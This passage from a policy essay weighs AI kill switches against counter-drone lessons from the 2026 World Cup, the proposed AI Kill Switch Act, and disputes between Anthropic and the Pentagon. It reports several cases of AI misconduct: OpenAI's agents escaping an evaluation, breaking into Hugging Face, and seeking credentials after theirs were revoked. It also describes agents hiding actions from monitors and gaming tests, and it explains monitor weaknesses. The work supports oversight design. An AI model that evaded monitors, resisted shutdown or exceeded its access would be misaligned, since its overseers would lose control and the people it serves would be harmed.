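The Pentagon and the FAA then tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico over the weekend of 7 March (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). C4ISRNET (2026) reports that testers fired at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground for up to eight seconds, at the laser's maximum effective range, and found no structural damage. This test can't show whether the beam would dazzle a pilot, but the result suggests that earlier testing could have prevented the closure in El Paso.

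On 10 April the two agencies signed an agreement allowing the laser's use along the border. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement lets officials approve some uses in advance, which should make emergency closures rarer.

The laser also runs automatic checks whenever somebody presses the fire button, and it doesn't fire if any check fails. The checks include whether the beam is pointing away from protected zones and whether the laser has locked onto a target properly. An AI developer could likewise require several conditions to be met before a disabling tool acts. However, none of the manufacturer's examples of these checks concerns who owns the target, so a laser correctly locked onto CBP's drone could have passed all of them.

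Despite these mistakes, there is some evidence that the laser has had benefits. In September 2026, CBS News cited military officials who said the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by three-quarters. The military is assessing its own weapon over a short period, and smugglers may have moved their flights elsewhere. Still, even a temporary fall of that size would be a substantial benefit.

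Reviewing safety before deployment has since become the general approach. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes an agreement that five US departments signed in November. The FAA will assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks aircraft need more protection.

### Falling debris and 90 seconds to decide

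Even when defenders identify a drone correctly, stopping it can hurt people. A projectile, an interceptor or the drone itself may fall on the crowd, and jamming carries a similar risk because the drone still has to come down. CSIS explains that this danger created a strong preference at the World Cup for capturing drones over destroying them. The net system that officials chose tows the drone away intact, which also gives investigators more to examine than burnt wreckage would.

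Officials had roughly 90 seconds from detecting a drone to decide what to do. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1,350 metres in that time. The no-fly zone around each stadium extended three and a half miles, a distance the same drone would take more than six minutes to fly. Officials probably had less time than that because some drones fly faster, take off inside the zone or reach it undetected.

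Ninety seconds gives officials little time to find out who is flying a drone and why. The drone may keep flying while they decide, but an AI developer can often get more time by holding an agent's next action while somebody checks.

Defenders can also interfere with each other. One agency's jammer can disrupt another's radios, and CSIS warns that two agencies' sensors can blind each other. Companies dealing with the same AI agent could have a similar problem. If the agent's developer is watching a bank account to find the agent's operator, and the bank closes the account, the developer may lose the trail.

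### False navigation signals in airliners

Jamming and spoofing reach much further than debris. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres to Earth, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. A signal meant to mislead a drone can also mislead an airliner many miles away. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes maps that shift by miles and "pull up" alarms that sound when the aircraft is at a safe height.

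IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives the number of GPS losses per 1,000 flights:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

Aircraft record this data automatically, so the figures don't depend on pilots filing reports. The rate has doubled since 2021 but barely rose in 2025. That small rise may understate the problem, because a spoofed receiver can keep reporting a position even though it is false. IATA is still developing a way to measure spoofing in this data.

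Reports of spoofing have risen much faster, by 193 per cent compared with 2023, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. European regulators counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). In 2026 Hunt reported an estimate that satellite-navigation interference was affecting around 900 flights a day. Finland's communications agency received 421 reports of interference in January and February 2026, about one and a half times the monthly rate in 2025, when it received 1,704 over the whole year.

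Counter-drone equipment causes only some of this GPS interference. Faulty television transmitters and small personal jammers also cause it, and armies use false signals against missiles as well as drones. But IATA calls military forces the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference, and Hunt says drones and missiles are the usual targets.

Pilots can navigate without GPS, and most of the pilots Hunt quotes consider the risk manageable. The worst case combined GPS loss with other dangers. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, where fog made landing difficult. After two failed attempts to land, the crew turned back. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board.

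Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that missiles fired at a Ukrainian drone were responsible. Interference was therefore not the main cause, but Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks the plane would very likely have landed an hour earlier without it.

Pilots also learn to distrust their instruments because of the interference. Some switch off terrain alarms that have been wrong too often, so they get no warning if they are too low. People who monitor AI agents could easily develop the same habit, because most alerts about a rare threat are false even when the detector is good.

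### Why most stops could be mistakes

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a developer's customers run one million agent sessions, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It catches nine hostile sessions and stops about 1,000 innocent ones:

correct stops ÷ all stops = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

More than 99 per cent of the stops are therefore mistakes. There are about 100,000 innocent sessions for each hostile one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than catches. The detector's error rates alone are not enough to calculate the share of mistaken stops, because it also depends on how rare hostile sessions are.

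A second check that uses different evidence helps a great deal. If it confirms 90 per cent of the hostile sessions it sees and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, the system still stops about eight hostile sessions and ten innocent ones, so 45 per cent of stops are now correct. Roughly one more hostile session gets through than with a single check.

The improvement is smaller if both checks wrongly flag the same innocent sessions. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alarms come from authorised security testers, and the second check wrongly confirms half of them. It also confirms eight other innocent sessions, so there are 108 wrongful stops, and only 7 per cent of stops are correct. Asking customers to register their tests in advance might help more than adding a third detector.

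| Method | Hostile sessions stopped | Innocent sessions stopped | Stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
| With a second check that testers often fail | 8.1 | about 108 | 7% |

The result also depends on what the developer counts as hostile. If 1,000 of the million sessions were fraudulent, the same detector would stop 900 of them and 999 legitimate ones, so 47 per cent of its stops would be correct. So a detector that works tolerably against common fraud can be nearly useless on its own against a rare catastrophe.

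Drone defenders have the same difficulty picking out hostile flights, because most flights are legal, as Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's account bans give some real evidence of wrongful stops. About 3 per cent of appeals succeeded in each half of 2025, but 11 per cent did in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The overturned bans were still only 0.4 per cent of all bans, far below the error rate in the invented example. This is probably partly because spam and other common abuses are easier to identify than a rare attack, and partly because many wrongly banned customers never appeal.

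### When to slow an agent down before stopping it

A developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alert and shutting the agent down. TechTarget recommends a layered approach, in which a minor fault leads to a slowdown or a limited block and only a serious one leads to a complete stop. The response can become stronger as evidence accumulates:

| Response | What it does | When it makes sense |
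|---|---|---|
| Slow | Limits how many actions the agent can take each minute | The evidence is weak and any harm would build up gradually |
| Restrict | Blocks risky actions, such as payments, and allows the rest | Most of the possible harm comes from a few actions |
| Suspend | Pauses the session and keeps its state | The evidence is fairly strong, or a check will be quick |
| Shut down | Ends the session and revokes its access | Someone has confirmed the threat, or waiting is too dangerous |

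Whether to wait for a second check depends on how much harm a hostile agent could do in the meantime. If p is the chance that a flagged session is hostile, stopping it immediately is worthwhile when

p × harm during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful stop

With the detector alone, p is 0.9 per cent, so the developer should stop the agent at once only if the damage a hostile agent would do during the check is more than about 111 times the cost of a wrongful stop. If a wrongful stop costs a customer $50, that threshold is about $5,600. An agent slowly mapping a network probably wouldn't do that much damage in five minutes, but one emptying a company's bank account could.

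Reducing the cost of a mistake lowers the threshold as much as improving the detector does. If pausing the session costs the customer only $1, the threshold falls to about $111. A developer can therefore justify a pause on much weaker evidence than a ban would require.

Starting with a mild restriction also has risks. An agent that notices the restriction might copy itself elsewhere or look for other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did after responders revoked theirs in July. A human operator who notices might destroy evidence. A graduated response is best when the first step already prevents the worst harm and the agent can't easily get around it. If an agent has already escaped one restriction, adding another will probably waste time.

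### What a sudden stop can break

Stopping an agent by mistake can do much more harm than delaying its work. Suppose an agent is refunding 300 customers, and the developer stops it after it has paid the 140th but before it has recorded the payment. If another agent takes over from the records, it will pay that customer again. A database can often undo an unfinished change, but nobody can unsend an email, and recovering a bank transfer may take weeks.

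TechTarget describes a gentler option called session quarantine, which suspends a problematic task or queue without crashing the agent or the software that depends on it. The agent can resume once someone corrects the problem. If they can't, they may be able to restore files and databases to an earlier, safe state.

Other services may also depend on the agent. If several agents share a credential, revoking it stops all of them, including any that are processing orders or answering customers.

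Some safety features make such interruptions more likely. TechTarget suggests an agent should lock itself or limit what it can do if it loses contact with its kill switch. This stops a rogue agent from escaping control by cutting the connection, but an ordinary network fault could then halt thousands of agents that are working properly. A hospital might prefer a limited mode that lets an agent finish recording a patient's results but not start anything new.

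A hard stop can also destroy evidence, because it ends the software environment in which the agent runs, and anything held only in that environment's memory may disappear. Investigators might then be unable to tell whether the agent was following its operator's instructions, had picked up hostile text from a web page, or had malfunctioned on its own. That would make it hard to prevent a repeat, or for an honest customer to prove the developer wrong.

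The remedy is to keep logs where the agent can't alter them and, when there is time, to copy the agent's state before ending the session. Copying takes longer than switching the machine off, so the developer has to decide in advance in which cases the shutdown can wait. TechTarget recommends regular drills to test how quickly a stop works and whether it revokes the agent's credentials. These drills could also reveal which other services fail when the agent is stopped, just as an earlier test of the laser might have given the FAA the information it needed about El Paso.

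### The harm done by waiting

People who favour quick stops can reply that waiting also harms people. OpenAI's staff saw a genuine warning on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, and two weeks later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A customer who loses an afternoon's work to a mistaken stop can complain to the developer. But if a hostile agent steals someone's data, that person may never learn that the developer had a chance to prevent it. Companies that respond mainly to complaints will therefore tend to stop too few agents.

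The stops in the invented example are easier to justify when one hostile session could cause a disaster. If each of the 1,000 innocent customers loses ten minutes, they lose about 167 hours in total. Preventing nine attacks on hospitals would be well worth that delay, even though more than 99 per cent of the stops were wrong.

This reply is stronger for agents than for drones, because a developer can often resume a paused agent where it left off. Some measures against agents, such as the worldwide internet shutdown that Vermeer considered, would be much harder to reverse.

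But a pause does little harm only if somebody reviews it promptly. At ten minutes a review, one person would need more than four working weeks to clear 1,000 false alarms, and an agent that waits that long has in effect been shut down. Tired reviewers may also start approving everything, like pilots who silence their alarms. A developer that pauses agents on a single alert needs enough staff to restart those flagged by mistake within minutes. Banning the agents' owners on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

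## Who may order a shutdown, and how the power can be abused

The fifth premise also covers deliberate abuse. The likelihood of abuse depends on who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and who can overrule them. For years, American law gave so few people authority to stop drones that most venues had no protection. The United States has no shutdown law for AI yet, but a detailed bill has been before Congress since July 2026. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also tested how courts treat a government that uses security powers against an AI company.

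### Who may bring down a drone in the United States

Until December 2025, no state or local police officer in the United States could legally bring down a drone. According to CSIS, only a few federal agencies had that power, mainly the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department, and they couldn't keep up with demand. They met 77 of the 121,000 requests made since 2018, or about one in 1,600. The total probably overstates the need, since a venue loses nothing by asking. But even if only one request in a hundred was serious, the agencies met about 6 per cent of the serious ones.

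Venues couldn't fill the gap themselves. A stadium that bought a jammer could still have had nobody on site who was allowed to use it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026) quotes John Junell, security chief of the concert promoter Live Nation, who told Congress in May 2025 that a private company had no authority to counter drones. He added that the police often lacked both the authority and the equipment.

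In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which lets trained state and local officers take down drones. But officers could not use this power until the government set training standards and listed approved equipment. It did so in an interim rule that took effect on 1 July, in the middle of the World Cup and before the public could comment.

For the opening weeks, the host cities relied on a workaround. Sixty local officers, five or six for each of the 11 cities, took a two-week FBI course in Alabama and became temporary federal officers who could act only under federal supervision. Money for equipment came much faster, with $250 million reaching the host states 25 days after the application deadline.

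Agencies also had to settle who would give the order. On a military base, the commander decides. At the World Cup, the FBI was in charge in three cities and parts of DHS in the other eight, with military and state police units supporting them. Officials rehearsed the arrangement in January, and a rear admiral who took part said the aim was to keep agencies from asking one another "Who's the decision maker?" during a crisis.

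A disabling tool therefore protects little unless someone is allowed to use it and has practised doing so. An AI developer already has the authority to shut down its own hosted models but may lack practice, as OpenAI's hesitation on 27 June suggests. A government that wants to stop an AI agent may see the danger but have no clear power to act, roughly as American police forces did before 2025.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

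Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create that power on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if its AI system took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices to develop; the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar; and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

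Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut the whole system down.

DHS, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

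If DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order the company to act. It must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but it doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users of the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS checks compliance and reports to Congress.

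A company that objects has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails. A company could therefore be offline for a week before its request is denied. It can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not settle whether that court could suspend the order while it considers the case.

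Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order would cost it far more than obeying. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might be able to afford the fine, but DHS could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

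### Which incidents would count

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident if they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
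- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of the four requires any harm. A coding agent that disables a failing test and hides this from its monitor might meet the definition of concealment, even though the damage is trivial. Lieu and Moran had good reason to leave out a harm threshold, since waiting for ten deaths would defeat the purpose of an early warning. But a low threshold gives DHS many occasions to issue an order, and only the requirement that the order be proportionate limits what DHS can do in each case.

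In other respects the definitions are surprisingly narrow. The table below applies them to several real and invented cases. It is a reading of the bill's text, which no court has interpreted.

| Case | Could DHS order a shutdown? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent pursues a goal of its own in ordinary use | Yes | This is loss of control, even without harm |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | The incident began in a structured test of an unreleased model |
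| Researchers find a way around a hosted model's safeguards | Probably not | No incident has occurred yet |
| A criminal uses a hosted agent to steal | Doubtful | The operator intended the agent's conduct |
| A criminal runs a downloaded model | No | The criminal doesn't earn $500 million from offering it to others |

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that helped prompt it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS might answer that the test stopped being structured when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Settling that legal dispute could take far longer than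 an emergency allows.

Criminal use of hosted agents is a larger gap, because misuse is far more common than loss of control. Conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" could include anything the developer didn't intend, which would bring ordinary crime within the bill, but the phrase more naturally means conduct that neither of them intended. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, however much damage it did, unless Claude had also hidden something from its monitors.

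### Why the bill offers little against downloaded copies

The bill applies to companies that sell access to large AI systems, so it doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model for their own purposes. It also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. If Alibaba sold enough access to its hosted models to fall within the bill, it could obey a DHS order by switching off its servers, but downloaded copies of Qwen would keep running.

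Rep. Ted Lieu has justified the bill mainly by what hosted models do. In August, his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quoted him as saying that "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. Starting with hosted models is reasonable, because the most capable models are hosted and their developers can stop them.

DHS could narrow the gap for downloaded models slightly, though no definition would give developers control over copies on other people's computers. The bill would require DHS to revise the bill's definitions every year and to consider, among other factors, how a model's weights are made available. The bill might already cover a cloud company that earns enough from selling access to an open-weight model, and DHS could lower the thresholds to cover more of these companies.

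### The bill's prospects

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has already blocked a weaker bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The bill, from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require developers of advanced AI to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance it on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.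 Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, since hardly any prescription software costs $100 million to develop and earns $500 million a year. It still has some merit, because a company that builds a covered model into its own product could be covered too, and DHS could lower the thresholds later. Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, but it leaves the decision with the people who would lose most from a shutdown, and OpenAI's response in June gives reason to doubt that they will always act in time.

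### A shutdown without a shutdown law

The US government has caused one large AI shutdown using a law meant for something else. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

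The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, it said, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The department lifted the controls later that month. As with the unregistered Ukrainian satellite terminals, honest users lost their service because the provider couldn't tell them apart from the people it had to exclude.

Lieu argues that the episode supports his bill, because Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that a graduated power would have suited the problem better, but his bill might not have supplied one in this case. Its emergency power applies only after a covered incident has occurred, and a researcher's discovery that a safeguard can fail isn't obviously one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill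 Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to both the export controls and the Hugging Face break-in.

The June order also weakens the argument that Congress can prevent abuse by declining to pass a shutdown law. A determined government will find another power, probably one with fewer conditions. But officials will use a convenient power more often than an inconvenient one, so the bill's conditions have to restrain them enough to offset the added convenience.

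### An attacker could seize the switch or provoke its use

A tool that stops thousands of agents at once is a tempting target. An attacker who controlled it could stop a hospital's agents during a ransomware attack, or a bank's fraud checks during a theft. Within a week of the World Cup's opening match, an Iran-linked group said it had broken into the FBI's counter-drone feeds. A cybersecurity company found that the supposed proof was marketing footage from 2024, so the incident is evidence that hostile groups are interested in such systems, but not that they can break into them.

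Access to a shutdown tool may be easier to steal than access to the model itself, because on-call staff must be able to use the tool quickly at any hour. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of the company's monitoring, and credentials for a shutdown tool would be as valuable to a rogue agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

Developers of hosted models can reply that they already have this weakness, since anyone who took over the servers could switch off the model even without a purpose-built tool. Under Lieu's bill, DHS would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the bill would not give Washington a remote control. Anyone forging an order would have to deceive staff who could phone the department to check. The reply is weaker for open-weight models and for chips that need a licence to run, because the developer or licence issuer would be adding a way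 to stop machines that nobody could stop remotely before.

An attacker might also provoke the authorities into using the switch. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants an American model offline during a crisis. It could try to manipulate a few of that model's agents into hiding their actions from a monitor, then make sure DHS finds out. Suspending those few accounts would be proportionate, but officials under pressure might do more. Working out who caused the incident would take time, as the players in RAND's exercise found. The bill's milder measures would let officials slow or restrict the system while they investigate.

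### A government could punish a company or a critic

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they also told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. Defence contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

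The court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on all but one of its claims. Federal judge Rita Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security", and called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Her conclusion that the government had used a security power to punish an AI company for its views is unusually direct evidence for the objection. The designation didn't stop Claude from running for anyone else, but a shutdown order could have.

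The AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed such an order without a covered incident, but the bill's definitions make one fairly easy to find. Developers of frontier models regularly publish examples of their models working around restrictions or concealing what they did. Many of these examples come from tests, which don't count, but a hostile official would need only one from outside testing. The bill would also require the company to report incidents to DHS. Companies that feared their reports would be used against them might look less hard for incidents, which would make everyone less safe.

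The power to suspend individual accounts could threaten lawful speech more than a full shutdown would, because few people would notice. DHS could identify an account as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. If a newspaper were using a hosted agent to search leaked government documents, an official might include its account in an order after a covered incident, on the grounds that handling the documents was illegal. Only the company could ask DHS to reconsider or use the bill's route to the appeals court, and it might not think one customer was worth the trouble.

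The bill places real limits on this power. The incident must already have happened, the response must be proportionate, Congress gets a report, and a court can review the order. A court could also check whether a covered incident took place more easily than it could assess a general claim about national security. But the D.C. Circuit, which would hear these cases, was deferential to security judgements when it heard Anthropic's other challenge in September. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders and no deadline for the report to Congress.

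### A company could use the switch for its own ends

Developers can also abuse the power, even without an incident or an order. A developer might cut off a customer that competes with it or has criticised it, and call this a safety measure. SpaceX's control of Starlink raised a similar fear in wartime, because a private company could decide which army's drones stayed connected. The dispute over DJI's encrypted signals was likewise about whether customers could trust a company that held the only key.

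The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut systems down, but it does not limit when they may use that ability for their own reasons. Competition discourages abuse somewhat, since a developer known for disconnecting its customers would lose business. But that protection works slowly, and a customer such as DoorDash would need months to replace a model built into a larger system.

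People will often disagree about whether a company is abusing its control. Anthropic's supporters think a developer that refuses to let its model guide autonomous weapons is taking responsibility for its product, while the Pentagon sees a contractor overruling the military on how to fight. Better shutdown technology can't settle this disagreement, and would make it more serious by helping the company enforce its view. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by listing the grounds for a shutdown, requiring notice except in emergencies, and sending disputes to someone outside the company.

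### Customers may distrust a product its maker can disable

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in Anthropic's challenge under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

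Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the law against hostile states and other bad actors, so a supply chain risk required some ill intent. The majority disagreed and held that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", because it read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control skilfully and "deny" as to refuse.

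Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, which represents technology companies, agrees with her but has an obvious interest in a narrow reading. Her description of the ruling also comes from a dissent, so later courts may not apply the ruling that broadly.

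The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. Their more fundamental difference is over how far judges should trust the government when it invokes national security. Some of the D.C. Circuit's concerns went beyond Anthropic and could apply to any large AI model. At the May hearing, Katsas called Anthropic's model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao described it as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

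The September ruling puts developers in an awkward position. Lieu's bill would require the largest ones to be able to shut their systems down, and DHS would have to consider requiring them to be able to disable particular capabilities. But the Pentagon could treat a developer's willingness to use those controls as a security risk, so a developer might lose contracts with one part of the government for complying with another. Congress could fix part of this by providing that keeping a legally required shutdown ability is not in itself a supply chain risk.

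Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects customers to react in the opposite way. He argues that developers will be able to sell agents for higher-stakes work if they can monitor and shut them down. He offers no sales figures, but his prediction is compatible with the Pentagon's distrust, because customers want someone to be able to stop a malfunctioning agent and would usually prefer to do it themselves. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch gives the customer that control.

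An army has a stronger reason than most customers to reject a shutdown switch that the developer controls, since it may need the system most when the developer objects to its use. It could run the model on its own servers, where the developer has much less control, or use an open-weight model. If many other customers did the same, the developer could disable fewer agents, and some of those it couldn't reach would later go wrong. A developer that uses its switch carelessly could therefore make the switch less useful for everyone.

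### Safeguards for whoever controls the switch

Some safeguards make abuse harder, and others only make it easier to discover. Lieu's bill contains parts of several.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs | In the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | One official, or a thief with one person's credentials, acting alone | Time, especially at night | DHS must consult two other officials but can overrule them |
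| Narrow scope | Stopping a whole product to reach one account | Harm may continue elsewhere | Orders must be proportionate but don't expire |
| Logs | Hiding who gave an order, or why | Storage, and some loss of privacy | Companies preserve records; DHS reports to Congress |
| Drills | Confusion about who decides, and switches that don't work | Staff time and brief interruptions | No requirement |
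| Outside audit | Orders with no good reason behind them | Outsiders see sensitive information | DHS checks the company's compliance, but no outsider checks DHS's reasons |

Two-party approval works only if the two people are independent. Two officials who answer to the same president may both approve an order he wants, just as two monitors that use the same logs may miss the same agent. A better rule would require agreement from someone the government can't easily dismiss, such as a judge. For a company's own shutdowns, the second person might come from a safety team that doesn't report to the sales department.

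Requiring two people also makes it more likely that nobody can act in time. Suppose that each authorised person is reachable within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A company with two such people, both of whom must approve, can act promptly only 81 per cent of the time. If it authorises three people and requires any two, the figure rises to about 97 per cent:

(3 × 0.9² × 0.1) + 0.9³ = 0.972

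If a shutdown requires two people's approval, a thief who stole one person's credentials couldn't order it alone. Where even a ten-minute wait for the second approval is too long, one person could have the power to pause an agent for an hour, with a second person's approval needed to extend the pause. This allows quick action while giving some protection against abuse, because a short pause does less damage than a shutdown. Counter-drone teams can't reverse their decision once they have shot a drone down.

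Narrow scope may be the most valuable protection for ordinary customers. An order that covers one account for 24 hours gives an official much less power than one that covers a whole model indefinitely. The official can renew the order, but each time must give reasons and let the company object. The main risk is that a capable agent moves to another account before the next order arrives, so the limit needs an exception for agents that have already escaped one restriction.

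Drills are the cheapest of the five and the easiest to neglect. A company can have a shutdown ability on paper for years and not learn that its list is missing a checkpoint until a real emergency, as happened to OpenAI. The government also needs practice. If DHS has never sent a shutdown order before, the company's on-call engineer might spend the first hour working out whether the order is genuine. In a yearly exercise, DHS could send a test order and the company could stop a harmless copy of its model. This would measure the delay and give both sides a tested way to confirm an order.

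Logs and audits can discourage further abuse, though they come too late to prevent the first. The company's records should show what the agent did, and DHS's should show who asked for the order and what evidence they had. The public might see neither, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help the next attacker. An inspector who could see both sets of records, and who had to publish how many orders lacked adequate evidence, could protect those details and still expose a department that used its power to retaliate.
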